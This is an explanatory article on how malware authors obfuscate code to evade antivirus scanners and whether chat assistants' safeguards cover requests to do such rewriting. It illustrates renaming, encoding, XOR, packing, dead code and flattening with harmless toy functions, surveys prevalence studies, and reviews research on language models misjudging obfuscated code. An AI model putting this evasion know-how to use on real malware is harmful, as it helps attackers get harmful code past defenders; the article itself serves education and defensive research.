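# Code obfuscation of malware and whether chat assistants will rewrite it on request

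## What is code obfuscation, and who uses it?

Code obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it is harder to understand or recognise but still behaves the same. Software companies use it to keep competitors and pirates from reading their code. Malware is software written to harm, spy on or take control of a computer without its owner's consent, and the people who write it use obfuscation to get it past antivirus scanners. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT can now obfuscate code for anyone who pastes it in, and the companies that make them have to decide which requests the assistants should refuse.

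A toy example in the language Python shows the idea. This function adds a delivery charge of 5 to a price:

```python
def total(price):
    return price + 5
```

And this is the same function after obfuscation:

```python
def q(z):
    return z - ~4
```

Both versions return 25 when given 20. The second replaces the descriptive names and turns the addition into a subtraction. The tilde flips every bit of a whole number, which makes 4 into −5, and subtracting −5 adds 5. Nothing else changes as long as the rest of the program calls the function by its new name. But a person has to work out what the second version does, and a search for the text "price + 5" no longer finds it.

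Real tools go further. *Browser Fingerprinting* (2019), a survey of how websites identify visitors' browsers, prints one harmless function for the Fibonacci numbers in three equivalent versions. The plain version takes seven lines. The second version removes the spacing and replaces "if" and "else" with symbols, so the function fits on one short line. Programmers call this minification and use it to make web pages load faster; the loss of readability is a side effect. The obfuscated version starts with unpacking code, followed by a template of the function with numbers in place of the words, and then a list of those words. When the script runs, the unpacking code puts the words back and runs the result.

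### Programs, payloads and scanners

Programmers write source code, which is text that other programmers can read. For languages such as C, a tool called a compiler translates this text into compiled code, the machine instructions that a processor runs. Few people can read those instructions directly, and working out what they do, known as reverse engineering, is slow. Code can be obfuscated before or after compiling. JavaScript, the language of web pages, reaches the browser as source code, which any visitor can inspect. *CASCADE* (2025), a paper on a tool that Google uses to undo obfuscation, gives this as the reason both defenders and attackers obfuscate JavaScript so often.

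Analysts divide a malicious program into the payload, which does the harm (such as locking the victim's files for ransom), and the code that delivers or hides it. One common way to hide a payload is with a packer, a tool that stores a program in compressed or encrypted form together with code that restores it when it runs. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) describes the simplest design, in which the restoring code rebuilds the original program in memory and jumps to its first instruction. Until then, the file on disk holds little more than what looks like random data. A crypter is a packer made to defeat antivirus software.

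Scanners look for malware in three main ways. The oldest is to check files for signatures, which are fixed patterns that identify known malware, such as a sequence of bytes or a file hash (a short code computed from the whole file that changes if any byte changes). This method rarely makes mistakes on malware that somebody has already catalogued, but it struggles with the volume of new files. Aghakhani and colleagues cite a count of more than 680,000 new files a day at VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through dozens of antivirus products. Some of those files are old malware that has been repacked.

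Static analysis means examining a program's code or file without running it. A scanner may check which operating-system functions the program calls, what text it contains and how random its bytes look. Many products pass these features to a machine-learning model trained on large collections of files labelled benign or malicious. Static analysis is quick and fairly safe, but it relies on the program's form, which obfuscation changes.

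In dynamic analysis, the scanner runs the program in a controlled environment and monitors its behaviour. Obfuscation doesn't change that behaviour, so this method should still detect obfuscated malware. But it needs far more computing power, and malware often checks for signs of a test environment and hides its malicious behaviour when it finds them.

### Who obfuscates, and why

The fullest data on legitimate use comes from Android apps, where developers use obfuscation to hinder rivals who republish an app under another name or take it apart to steal its ideas. Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store*, trained classifiers to recognise obfuscated apps and ran them on 548,967 apps. They found obfuscation in 56.25% of all the apps, about 66% of those last updated in 2023, and around 93% of the 1,000 top-ranked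 apps. Casino games had the highest share of any genre, at 80%, as might be expected of apps that handle money and attract cheats. The classifiers were right for 87% to 92% of apps in sets they had not been trained on, so these figures are estimates, but they show that obfuscation is normal practice in this market. It is also convenient, because Google's standard kit for building Android apps includes a free obfuscator.

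*Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) identifies video games as the class of software that uses protection most. Vendors also pack programs to prevent licence abuse, make tampering harder or reduce file size. On the web, Or Katz of the internet company Akamai found legitimate sites hiding email addresses or code supplied by outside companies, according to Dark Reading's *JavaScript Packing Found in More Than 25% of Malicious Sites* (2021).

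Malware authors obfuscate code to gain time. Katz argues that obfuscated code requires more computing and human work from defenders, so a scam survives longer and earns more. Demand is large enough to support a trade, and *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) studies one market for crypting services, on the underground forum exploit.in.

Not everyone accepts that the legitimate uses of obfuscation justify it. Google (2018) argued on its security blog that obfuscation slows programs down and cannot protect JavaScript from a determined reverse engineer, since the code runs on the user's own machine. Google's *Code Readability Requirements* therefore forbid obfuscated code in Chrome extensions, though they allow minification. In 2018 more than 70% of the malicious or rule-breaking extensions that Google blocked contained obfuscated code. Judging how suspicious obfuscation is by itself also requires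 knowing what share of harmless programs use it.

### How common it is in benign and malicious software

Researchers have measured both shares most often for packed Windows programs. Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci tracked three million downloads on more than a million computers in 2014 for *Exploring the Long Tail of (Malicious) Software Downloads*. Aghakhani and colleagues used files that a security vendor had collected from its customers between 2015 and 2018. Qaiser, Tahir and colleagues (2026) assembled 100,000 malicious and 100,000 benign files for *ViPER*. In an experiment described in Dark Reading's *Unpacking Packed Malware*, researchers instead ran programs and counted those that unpacked themselves.

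| Source | Benign files packed | Malicious files packed | Malicious share divided by benign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahbarinia and colleagues | 54% | 58% | 1.07 |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | up to 50% | 75% | about 1.5 |
| Qaiser and colleagues | 73.08% | 76.20% | 1.04 |
| Dark Reading | 6% | 37% | about 6 |

The last column shows how much learning that a file is packed should change the estimated chance that it is malicious. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of files reaching a computer are malicious. Learning that a file is packed would raise that chance to 1.04% on the figures from Qaiser and colleagues, or to about 6% on Dark Reading's, and neither would justify blocking the file.

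These studies probably disagree largely because they define "packed" differently. Qaiser and colleagues used a free tool that looks for traces of known packers, and they counted installers as packed, which includes ordinary setup programs. In *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools*, Zhong, Qian and colleagues (2026) checked the verdicts of such tools by unpacking the files, and found that the tools recognised only 63.6% of packed files on average. Malware authors often prefer custom packers, which a tool built on known traces is likely to overlook, so the reported shares of malware that is packed may be too low. The shares for benign software may also be too low where a collection is mostly free software, whose developers have less to protect.

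The choice of packer is also weak evidence of whether a file is malicious. Of the 69 packers that Rahbarinia and colleagues identified, 35 appeared on both benign and malicious files. A commercial packer called Themida appeared only on malware in their data, yet legitimate companies buy it to protect their software. Aghakhani and colleagues used Themida to pack 613 harmless programs that come with Windows 10 and submitted them to VirusTotal. More than ten antivirus products flagged 564 of them as malicious. The likely cause is that when most of the packed files in a training set are malware, a detector learns to treat packing itself as a warning sign. Aghakhani and colleagues reproduced the problem by training a detector on packed malware and unpacked benign files, after which it raised false alarms on a large share of packed benign files. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) describes the same bias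 in the datasets that researchers use for training.

On Macs, by contrast, packing is a strong but rare sign of malware. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a study of macOS malware, found packing in 1.36% of malicious samples (610) and 0.01% of samples that scanners had not detected (six).

How common obfuscation appears in web scripts depends on whether minification counts. Moog, Demmel and colleagues (2021), in *Statically Detecting JavaScript Obfuscation and Minification Techniques in the Wild*, counted both together and found transformed code in 68.6% of scripts from websites and in 29% to 73% of malicious scripts, depending on the collection. An earlier survey of 967,149 scripts from the 100,000 most popular websites, *Studying Minified and Obfuscated Code in the Web*, found that 38% were transformed, most of them by minification. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) reports from that survey that under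 1% of the scripts were obfuscated in the strict sense. Katz's figures for Akamai also show little obfuscation on legitimate websites. He found it on 0.5% of them, and found the patterns of five known packers in 26% of 10,000 malicious JavaScript files. Comparing files with websites is rough, but these figures would make obfuscation about 50 times as common in malicious code. In the example with one malicious file in 100, an obfuscated file would then have roughly a one-in-three chance of being malicious, so most obfuscated files would still be harmless. The type of change is also some evidence, since Moog and colleagues saw mainly basic minification in benign scripts, whereas malicious ones more often disguised names and text.

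Unobfuscated code can still be malicious. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, examined 6,420 malicious packages from npm, the main public library of reusable JavaScript code, and found that 80.3% used no evasion technique. They attribute this to the lack of a compulsory scan before publication, which gave attackers little reason to hide their code. In a smaller sample of malicious Python packages, *One Detector Fits All* (2025) found some obfuscation in 40 of 92. All 40 used simple text encodings such as Base64, which anyone can reverse.

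### What a chat assistant's safeguards are

A chat assistant is a program built on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text and code that can write and rewrite both. Its safeguards are the measures that limit misuse. In refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline. Because the model learns when to refuse from these examples, its refusals can vary with the wording of a request. A company may add classifiers, separate models that read requests or answers and block those in a prohibited category, even when the assistant would have complied. Account monitoring checks a user's conversations for patterns of misuse, sometimes after the assistant has already helped, and can lead to a ban. Access controls determine who may use a model or capability. For instance, a company might reserve its strongest tools for security professionals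 whose identity it has verified. Refusals and classifiers mostly depend on the text of the request or answer, while monitoring can use an account's history and access controls can use what the company knows about the user.

The purpose of code is hard to judge from its text. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, observes in NYU's *ChatGPT shows promise of using AI to write malware* that legitimate software also does nearly everything malware does. Guo and colleagues give the example that the same JavaScript command can start a routine build script or give an attacker remote control of the machine. Obfuscation is an extreme case of dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Renaming variables and scrambling text involves the same work for a casino game as for a program that steals passwords, and the harm depends on what the code is hiding.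 The assistant may see only a fragment of that code, along with the user's claim that it belongs to a commercial product. The following sections examine whether refusals and filters still cover the request in that situation.

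## What does each obfuscation technique change, and what does it leave unchanged?

Some obfuscation techniques change only the names in a program, some hide its stored text, and others rearrange its instructions. Different scanners examine different parts of a program, so a technique that defeats one kind of detection may do nothing against another.

Every obfuscation technique has to preserve the program's behaviour. *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1997) counts only the behaviour the user experiences. The obfuscated program may run more slowly or use more memory, and it may even create extra files or send extra messages if the user doesn't notice them. *Can LLMs Obfuscate Code?* (Mohseni, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) writes the requirement as P(x) ≃ P′(x) for every valid input x, where P is the original program and P′ is the obfuscated one.

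A small Python function can show what each technique does:

```python
def greet():
    message = "hello"
    print(message)
```

To print "hello", Python has to make a system call, which is a request to the operating system for something a program cannot do alone, such as writing to the screen, opening a file or sending data over a network. On Linux the call used here is named "write", and it passes six bytes, one for each letter and one for the line break. Every version of the function ends in the same call with the same six bytes, so a tool that records system calls would log the same call each time. Programs that delete files or contact a server also have to go through the operating system, and rewriting their code does not hide the deletions or the network traffic.

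### Renaming variables and functions

Renaming replaces the words a programmer chose with meaningless ones:

```python
def a():
    b = "hello"
    print(b)
```

The text of the file is different, so its hash is too, and a signature based on the first file's hash will not match the second. But the logic is the same line for line. The name "print" also stays the same, because it belongs to Python, not to this program. Collberg and colleagues point out the same limit in Java, where programs refer to the standard library by name. An obfuscator can avoid this limit only by including its own replacement for the library function, which makes the program larger.

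In a program of 50,000 lines, an analyst can use function names such as "check_licence" or "send_report" to decide where to look. Without them, the analyst has to work out what each function does from its instructions. Losing the names makes almost no difference when there are only three lines to read.

Renaming often has no effect once a program has been compiled, because machine instructions refer to memory locations and registers (small storage slots inside the processor) rather than variable names. A C compiler discards variable names. Function names may remain in a separate list, but developers usually remove it before release. The original and renamed versions then normally produce identical instructions, and a signature taken from those instructions would match both. Renaming does last in Java, whose compiled files keep nearly all the information in the source code, which is why Collberg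 and colleagues chose Java programs as their subject. It also lasts in Python, whose compiled files keep names, and in JavaScript, which usually reaches the user as source code.

### Storing text as bytes

Computers store letters as numbers. In the standard code for English text, h is 104, e is 101, l is 108 and o is 111, so the function can hold the word as a list:

```python
def greet():
    print(bytes([104, 101, 108, 108, 111]).decode())
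```

A search of this Python file for "hello" finds nothing because the word is written as a list of numbers. When the line runs, Python turns the numbers back into text, and a search of the computer's memory would then find the word. A C compiler usually stores "hello" and this list of numbers as the same five bytes, so a search of the compiled C program would find the word either way.

Base64, which many of the malicious Python packages described earlier used, encodes the word "hello" as "aGVsbG8=". This changes the stored bytes, but anyone can decode them without a key.

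Encryption adds a key. A very weak form uses an operation called XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Applying XOR twice with the same key restores the original number. With the key 1, the five numbers become 105, 100, 109, 109 and 110, which spell "idmmn":

```python
def greet():
    print(bytes(n ^ 1 for n in [105, 100, 109, 109, 110]).decode())
```

The stored data no longer contains the word in any language. But the program has to carry the key to run, and here the key is visible on the same line. A stronger cipher would not remove this weakness. Collberg and colleagues argue that encrypting a program protects it only if decryption and execution both happen in hardware, because otherwise whoever controls the computer can intercept the decrypted code.

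A program can also replace stored text with a function that builds the text when needed. In one example, the function returns "AAA", "BAAAA" or "CCB" depending on the number it receives. It can also return "XCB", a decoy that the program never uses.

All these methods work against text signatures and static analysis of the words in a file. They can also slow an analyst considerably, because server addresses, error messages and file names are often the quickest clues to a program's purpose, but a hidden address still becomes visible when the program connects to it.

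### Packing and entropy

Packing transforms a whole program the way the last example transformed one word. *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2020) offers a test for distinguishing packing from other obfuscation. The original code in a packed file cannot run until the program restores it, whereas code obfuscated in other ways can run as it stands, however hard it is to read.

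Static analysis reveals almost nothing about the greeting function in a packed copy. But once the program has unpacked itself, an analyst can copy the computer's memory and recover the original instructions, usually with no other obfuscation. Many files packed with the same tool share the same unpacking code, so a scanner may also have a signature for it.

Packing also adds behaviour, because a packed program writes instructions into memory and then executes them. To detect this, Mantovani and colleagues ran each file in a virtual machine for up to 40 minutes, recorded every memory address it wrote to, and checked whether it later executed instructions stored there. They ignored short fragments and ordinary library code to reduce false alarms. Some legitimate software, such as the JavaScript engines in browsers, also generates instructions while it runs.

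Analysts measure how random the stored bytes of a packed program look with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the fraction of bytes that have a particular value, and the sum runs over every value that occurs. The result measures how hard it is to predict a byte from these frequencies alone. In "hello", the letters h, e and o each make up a fifth of the bytes and l makes up two fifths, so the entropy is 3 × 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.4 × 1.32, or about 1.92 bits per byte.

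A byte can take 256 values. If all of them are equally common, every p is 1/256, each logarithm is −8, and the entropy reaches its maximum of 8. Good encryption produces output close to this, because any value that appeared more often than the rest would be a clue to the content. Compression has a similar effect because it gives frequent patterns short codes, which removes the repetition that makes data predictable. English text averages about 4.7, according to figures that Mantovani and colleagues cite.

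Weak encryption may not raise entropy at all. XOR with the key 1 turns "hello" into "idmmn". The repeated l becomes a repeated m, so the entropy stays at 1.92. Alternating between the keys 1 and 3 gives the bytes 105, 102, 109, 111 and 110. These are all different, so the entropy rises to 2.32, the highest possible for five bytes. Mantovani and colleagues measured the same effect on 1,000 ordinary Windows program files. Unencrypted code had an average entropy of about 6.2, and XOR with a one-byte key left that unchanged. Two-byte keys raised it to 6.7 and three-byte keys to about 7.0, the threshold above which many tools treat a file as packed.

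Entropy is only a hint that a program is packed. Photographs and zip archives also score highly because they are compressed. A low score doesn't show that a program is unpacked, either. Mantovani and colleagues collected 50,000 malicious files in which every part scored below 7.0 and found that more than 30% were packed. That figure applies only to low-entropy malware, but it shows that exceptions are common. Some malware authors had lowered the score by adding repetitive filler to the encrypted data. Even a machine-learning classifier that used every static feature proposed in earlier research could not reliably separate the packed files in this group from the unpacked ones.

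### Inserting dead code

Dead code is code that never runs or whose result the program never uses:

```python
def greet():
    if 5 == 2:
        print("goodbye")
    print("hello")
```

If a program prints "goodbye" only when five equals two, it never prints the word, but a text search of the file still finds it. Dead code can therefore introduce misleading evidence into static analysis as well as obscure real evidence.

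This version would fool very few tools. Optimising compilers delete branches that can never run, and Collberg and colleagues give the same comparison as an example of useless obfuscation. Better attempts rely on an opaque predicate, a condition whose outcome the person writing the obfuscator knows in advance but an analysis tool has difficulty working out. One of their examples fits the greeting function, if x can be any whole number:

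```python
def greet(x):
    if x * x * (x + 1) * (x + 1) % 4 == 0:
        print("hello")
    else:
        print("goodbye")
```

The condition checks whether x²(x + 1)² is divisible by 4. It always is, because either x or x + 1 is even, and the square of an even number is a multiple of 4. But a reader who doesn't spot this has to consider both branches.

Collberg and colleagues concede that automatic theorem provers could handle this case, and suggest using harder mathematics, such as the Collatz problem. It concerns a loop that starts with any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. In 1997 nobody had proved that this always reaches 1, though people had checked every starting number up to 700 billion. A program could safely use the loop with smaller numbers, but a tool would have to solve an open problem to prove that the loop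 always ends.

An analyst can avoid the mathematics by running the program many times and noting which conditions always give the same result. This is informative but not conclusive, because a genuine leap-year check would also give the same result in every test run during an ordinary year.

Dead code is simpler to add to compiled programs. Mohseni and colleagues show a harmless sequence of nine machine instructions, then insert two that tell the processor to do nothing and one that copies a register into itself. The inserted bytes break any signature that covered an unbroken run of the original bytes. They also make the file longer and change how often each instruction appears, which can affect detectors that use those counts. The original instructions still run in the same order and make the same system calls.

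### Substituting equivalent instructions

There are many ways to write the same calculation. The list of numbers in the greeting function could contain sums:

```python
def greet():
    print(bytes([108 - 4, 100 + 1, 54 * 2, 54 * 2, 112 - 1]).decode())
```

Python works these sums out before it runs the function and keeps only the results, so the compiled form again contains 104, 101, 108, 108 and 111. De Sutter (2025), in *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, warns that a compiler can similarly remove part of the obfuscation from a mixed Boolean-arithmetic expression if the values in it happen to be constant. These expressions combine ordinary arithmetic with operations on individual bits. The delivery-charge function in the previous section, which replaced "+ 5" with "− ~4", contained a very small example.

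Substitutions are more likely to last when an obfuscator makes them after compiling. Processors offer several ways to do most things. For example, a program can set a register to zero by storing a zero there or by subtracting the register from itself. It can also use a different register for the same job. In an example from Mohseni and colleagues, the instruction that adds 28 to the register EAX is 83 C0 1C in hexadecimal, and the one that adds 28 to EBX is 83 C3 1C. That one changed byte defeats a signature that requires an exact match at that position, but not one that allows any value there. The obfuscator must also update every later instruction that depends on the result to keep the program working correctly.

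A human analyst no longer sees familiar patterns, and may spend time on a long expression before realising that it adds two numbers. But the division into functions, the branches and the system calls are unchanged, so a tool that compares program structure may still find a match.

### Flattening control flow

Control flow is the order in which a program executes its instructions, including its branches and loops. Analysts often have a tool draw it as a graph, with a box for each block of instructions and arrows between them. Flattening cuts a function into blocks, places them side by side inside a loop, and uses a number to choose which block runs next:

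```python
def greet():
    state = 2
    while state != 0:
        if state == 1:
            print(word)
            state = 0
        elif state == 3:
            word = word + "lo"
            state = 1
        elif state == 2:
            word = "hel"
            state = 3
```

The number starts at 2, so the last block runs first and stores "hel". The number then becomes 3, and the middle block adds "lo". Finally it becomes 1, and the top block prints the word and ends the loop. The reader can no longer infer the order of execution from the order on the page, and the word "hello" doesn't appear in one piece in the code.

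On the graph, a straight line has become a hub with three spokes. Flattened functions tend to look like this whatever they do, so flattening weakens static detection that compares function shapes. A recording of the blocks as they run would still show 2, 3 and 1 in that order, and an analyst could use it to restore the sequence. Mohseni and colleagues illustrate a simpler change of the same kind, which shuffles a compiled program's blocks and joins them with jump instructions so they still run in the original order.

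Collberg and colleagues describe a more drastic method called table interpretation, now often called virtualisation. The obfuscator translates part of the program into instructions for an invented processor and adds an interpreter to run them. Each layer of interpretation makes that part roughly ten times slower, so they recommend it only for small sections or for code that needs strong protection. Themida, the commercial tool discussed earlier, includes such an interpreter. Copying a running program's memory defeats ordinary packing but not virtualisation, because the original instructions never reappear in memory. The analyst must first work out the invented instruction set. The interpreter still uses ordinary system calls to reach files, the screen or the network.

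### Polymorphic and metamorphic code

Virus writers automated these techniques so that a virus could apply them to its own copies. Encrypting a virus with a new key each time gives every copy a different body, but each copy also needs a decryptor, and if that stays the same, a scanner can use it as a signature. In 1990 a virus called Whale made this harder by choosing among a few dozen decryptors. The same year Mark Washburn wrote 1260, the first known polymorphic virus, which means that it re-encrypts the same payload in each copy and also varies the decryptor, for example by adding dead instructions. A better-known polymorphic virus by a hacker who used the name Dark Avenger followed in 1992.

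One copy of the greeting function might store "idmmn" with the key 1 and the next "jgnnm" with the key 2, but both still produce "hello" in memory. Antivirus companies therefore ran the start of a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, waited for the decrypted payload to appear, and checked it against ordinary signatures. This takes longer than scanning a file, but one signature can cover every copy.

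Metamorphic code rewrites its own instructions in each copy, using the dead code, substitutions and reordering described above, so there is no constant payload for a scanner to wait for. One copy of the greeting function might be the version with sums, and the next might be the flattened version. A typical metamorphic virus translates its machine code, including the part that does the rewriting, into a simpler temporary form, edits that, and translates the result back. MetaPHOR is one such virus, and its author published an account of its design in 2002.

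Malware that rewrites its own code is difficult to write, because a single mistaken edit can break all later copies. Mohseni and colleagues add that the rewriting code makes the malware larger and so easier to notice, which is one reason they tested whether a language model outside the malware could do the rewriting. A virus that overwrites files will still do so in every copy, whether it is polymorphic or metamorphic.

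### How researchers rate obfuscation

Collberg and colleagues sort obfuscation into four groups. Layout obfuscation changes names, spacing and comments. Data obfuscation changes how a program stores and encodes information, and control obfuscation changes the order or form of its calculations. Preventive obfuscation exploits weaknesses in the tools people use to reverse obfuscation. Their first paper rates each technique on potency, resilience and cost, and they added stealth a year later.

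Potency is the extent to which a technique confuses a human reader. It is defined as E(P′)/E(P) − 1, where P is the original program, P′ is the obfuscated version, and E is a measure of program complexity. A technique is potent if the result is above zero. One common measure counts the decisions in a function and adds 1. The original greeting function makes no decisions, so it scores 1. The flattened version has one loop condition and three tests, so it scores 5, and the potency of flattening it is 5/1 − 1 = 4.

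By the same measure, adding "if 5 == 2" has a potency of 1, although a simple tool can remove it. Resilience is meant to account for this by combining the effort of writing a program that undoes the obfuscation with the time and memory that program needs. The scale runs from trivial through weak, strong and full to one-way, which means that the obfuscator has discarded information, so nobody can reconstruct the original exactly.

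Cost is the extra time or memory the obfuscated program needs. A technique is rated "free" if that extra is a fixed amount, "cheap" if it grows in proportion to the size of the task, "costly" if it grows faster than that, and "dear" if it grows exponentially. Their ratings for some typical techniques follow.

| Technique | Group | Potency | Resilience | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing comments | Layout | High | One-way | Free |
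| Renaming | Layout | Medium | One-way | Free |
| Replacing a function call with the function's own code | Control | Medium | One-way | Free |
| Reordering statements | Control | Low | One-way | Free |
| Merging two variables into one | Data | Low | Weak | Free |
| Table interpretation | Control | High | Strong | Costly |

"A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations" gives no fixed rating for dead code or for text that a function builds, because the rating depends on how good the opaque predicate or the function is.

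*Manufacturing Cheap, Resilient, and Stealthy Opaque Constructs* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1998) introduced stealth, the degree to which obfuscated code blends in with the code around it. The paper noted that a technique can resist tools and still be obvious to a person. Its example is a condition that tests whether a 512-bit number is prime, which may be hard for an automatic tool to analyze but would stand out in almost any program. Stealth depends on the setting, and the same test might look ordinary in encryption software. Stealth matters for malware because looking unusual can be enough to trigger a closer inspection. Packing is highly resilient to static analysis but not very stealthy, as the entropy figures show.

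Researchers still use the four measures to describe obfuscation, but De Sutter considers them unsatisfactory. The complexity formulas were developed for ordinary software, and it is doubtful that they predict how hard even that software is to understand. Resilience includes the effort of building a tool to reverse the obfuscation, but once someone publishes such a tool, others can use it without repeating that effort. The one-way rating has also become less useful. Renaming removes a program's original names, but machine-learning tools can now suggest meaningful replacements, which may be all a reader needs.

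A more basic objection is that the measures don't account for the analyst's goal. De Sutter observes that people rarely restore the full original program and more often work around the protection. An analyst who needs only the address of the server a piece of malware contacts can run it and watch where it connects, without understanding the flattened code. He proposes eight criteria instead: relevance, effectiveness, robustness, concealment, stubbornness, sensitivity, predictability and cost. He also stresses that practitioners usually layer several techniques, whereas researchers often test them separately.

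### Is perfect obfuscation possible?

De Sutter holds that someone who fully controls the computer can always defeat practical obfuscation, given enough time and resources. Cryptographers have asked whether a mathematically stronger kind could exist. The best-known answer, from 2001, is negative, and *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) sets it out in full.

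"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" defines an ideal called the virtual black box. An obfuscated program meets it if anything someone can efficiently work out from the code could also be worked out only by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. The paper proves that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

A simplified version of the argument uses a program that contains three long, random secret numbers, A, B and C. Given A, the program returns B. Given another program, it runs that program on A and returns C if the result is B. In all other cases it returns nothing. Anyone with a working copy, however obfuscated, can run it on itself and get C, because the copy returns B when given A. Someone who can only submit inputs would have to guess A or produce a program that turns A into B, and both are practically impossible when the numbers are long and random. No obfuscation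 that preserves the program's behaviour can therefore stop someone who has the code from learning a secret that they couldn't find by submitting inputs alone.

Barak and colleagues construct programs whose entire original source code can be recovered by anyone with an obfuscated copy. This holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time, and even if it only has to preserve the program's answers with high probability. They also construct encryption and digital-signature schemes that are secure in normal use but reveal their secret key to anyone with an obfuscated copy of the program.

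The proof by Barak and colleagues doesn't show that every obfuscated program is easy to reverse. They describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived, and the proof gives an analyst no method for reading ordinary malware. It leaves open whether particular useful programs can be obfuscated perfectly, and it doesn't rule out weaker guarantees. It also doesn't address whether everyday obfuscation can slow an analyst down. In an informal essay on the result, Barak says that everyday obfuscation has only "fuzzy" security, meaning that its makers never state exactly what it protects against, so nobody can prove that it works, and users find out that it doesn't when somebody breaks it.

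A perfect virtual black box would also help malware authors less than it sounds. It would hide how the greeting function produces its output, but the function would still print "hello". Malware protected this way would still have to encrypt the victim's files or send out the stolen passwords.

Barak and colleagues suggested a weaker goal, now called indistinguishability obfuscation. Nobody should be able to tell which of two programs an obfuscated copy came from if the programs are the same size and always produce the same outputs. This does not guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden, because if every program with a certain behaviour reveals something, the obfuscated copy will reveal it too. After many failed attempts by researchers, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to construct it if four assumptions about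 the difficulty of certain mathematical problems hold. It is still unknown whether any version can withstand quantum computers. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, report that all current candidates based on lattices, the main hope for such a version, rely on new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken.

It is also far too slow to use. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) estimates in *Obfuscation (Part II)* that the mainstream schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer design called diamond iO is much faster but still infeasible, and it depends on less tested assumptions. In *Obfuscation*, the first part of the series, Vitalik (2026) compares the obfuscation that people actually use to the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet,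 because people regularly break both.

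## Can scanners and language models still recognise malware once it is obfuscated?

Obfuscation that an expert could eventually undo may still get malware past a scanner, which often has only seconds to judge a file. It easily defeats signatures and can also lead machine-learning detectors to flag harmless programs because they are packed. Language models are a newer kind of detector. Commercial and open-source tools increasingly extract text from a suspicious file and ask a model whether the file is malicious, according to Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a report from the security research group Cisco Talos.

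### Language models reading obfuscated code

Most of the available measurements concern finding vulnerabilities rather than recognising malware. A vulnerability is usually a mistake in a legitimate program, such as a missing check on the length of some text. Recognising malware means working out what a program was built to do, and the program may contain no mistakes. A model could be good at one task and poor at the other, so these studies are only indirect evidence about malware.

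*Digital Camouflage* (Böke and Torka, 2025) describes its subject as malware detection, but its samples were 40 C functions from a public dataset, 20 labelled vulnerable and 20 labelled safe. During compilation, a free obfuscator flattened their control flow, added branches that never run, substituted instructions and split up blocks of code. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 read the result in a text format that the compiler uses internally. They judged each function three times in separate chats, and the majority verdict counted.

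| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged (of 20), before and after | Safe functions wrongly flagged (of 20), before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 17, 16 | 5, 15 | 80%, 52.5% |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 15, 16 | 8, 13 | 67.5%, 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14, 18 | 8, 14 | 65%, 60% |

In Böke and Torka's counts, the models still flagged most of the vulnerable functions after obfuscation but began to flag most of the safe ones too. This is mainly the reverse of what they write at one point, that obfuscation leads the models to pass vulnerable functions as safe. Claude Sonnet 4 caught four more vulnerable functions after obfuscation, but by then it was flagging 32 of the 40 functions, and flagging all 40 would have caught all 20 vulnerable ones.

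Obfuscation therefore made a flag much weaker evidence that a function was vulnerable. Before obfuscation, ChatGPT-4o was 3.4 times as likely to flag a vulnerable function as a safe one. Afterwards the ratio was 1.07, making a flag about as uninformative as knowing that a Windows file is packed. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only 20 functions, but the ratio fell for all three models.

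*AttackonCTF* (2026) reports a similar rise in false alarms when models looked for flaws in hardware designs. In one set-up, full obfuscation cut the share of real flaws that models detected from 83.3% to 54.3%, and their accuracy from 67.2% to 15.5%. The more the text changed, the more nonexistent flaws the models reported. According to the paper, the models were looking for differences in the text instead of analysing security, so they treated harmless rewrites as possible flaws.

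*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study, covering 19 obfuscation techniques, four programming languages, 15 models and two coding agents, which are models that can use programming tools. Models scored higher if they also named the vulnerability's type and location. Obfuscation often lowered scores, but it sometimes raised them by removing misleading clues. For example, a reassuring function name can lead a model to miss a flaw in the function, and renaming the function removes that clue.

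Virtualisation and mixing in code from another language impaired detection the most. Models with fewer than eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) gave unstable results, and above that size, adding more parameters helped only a little. The coding agents found more vulnerabilities than the models on their own, but obfuscation affected them too.

Li and colleagues also found that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, did better on plain code but were more sensitive to obfuscation. They describe this as a trade-off between reasoning power and stability. The reasoning models' scores may have fallen more partly because they started higher, and a steeper fall doesn't show that they ended up below the other models. In the next experiments, reasoning models did comparatively well at cleaning up obfuscated code.

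Models can also look for the obfuscation itself. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026) found that they were best at spotting renamed classes and functions. Some had trouble recognising that an app was not obfuscated. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged many such apps, although it was reasonably good at naming the technique when there was one. Even perfect detection of obfuscation would do little to identify malware, because more than half the apps in Google's store are obfuscated.

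### Undoing the obfuscation first

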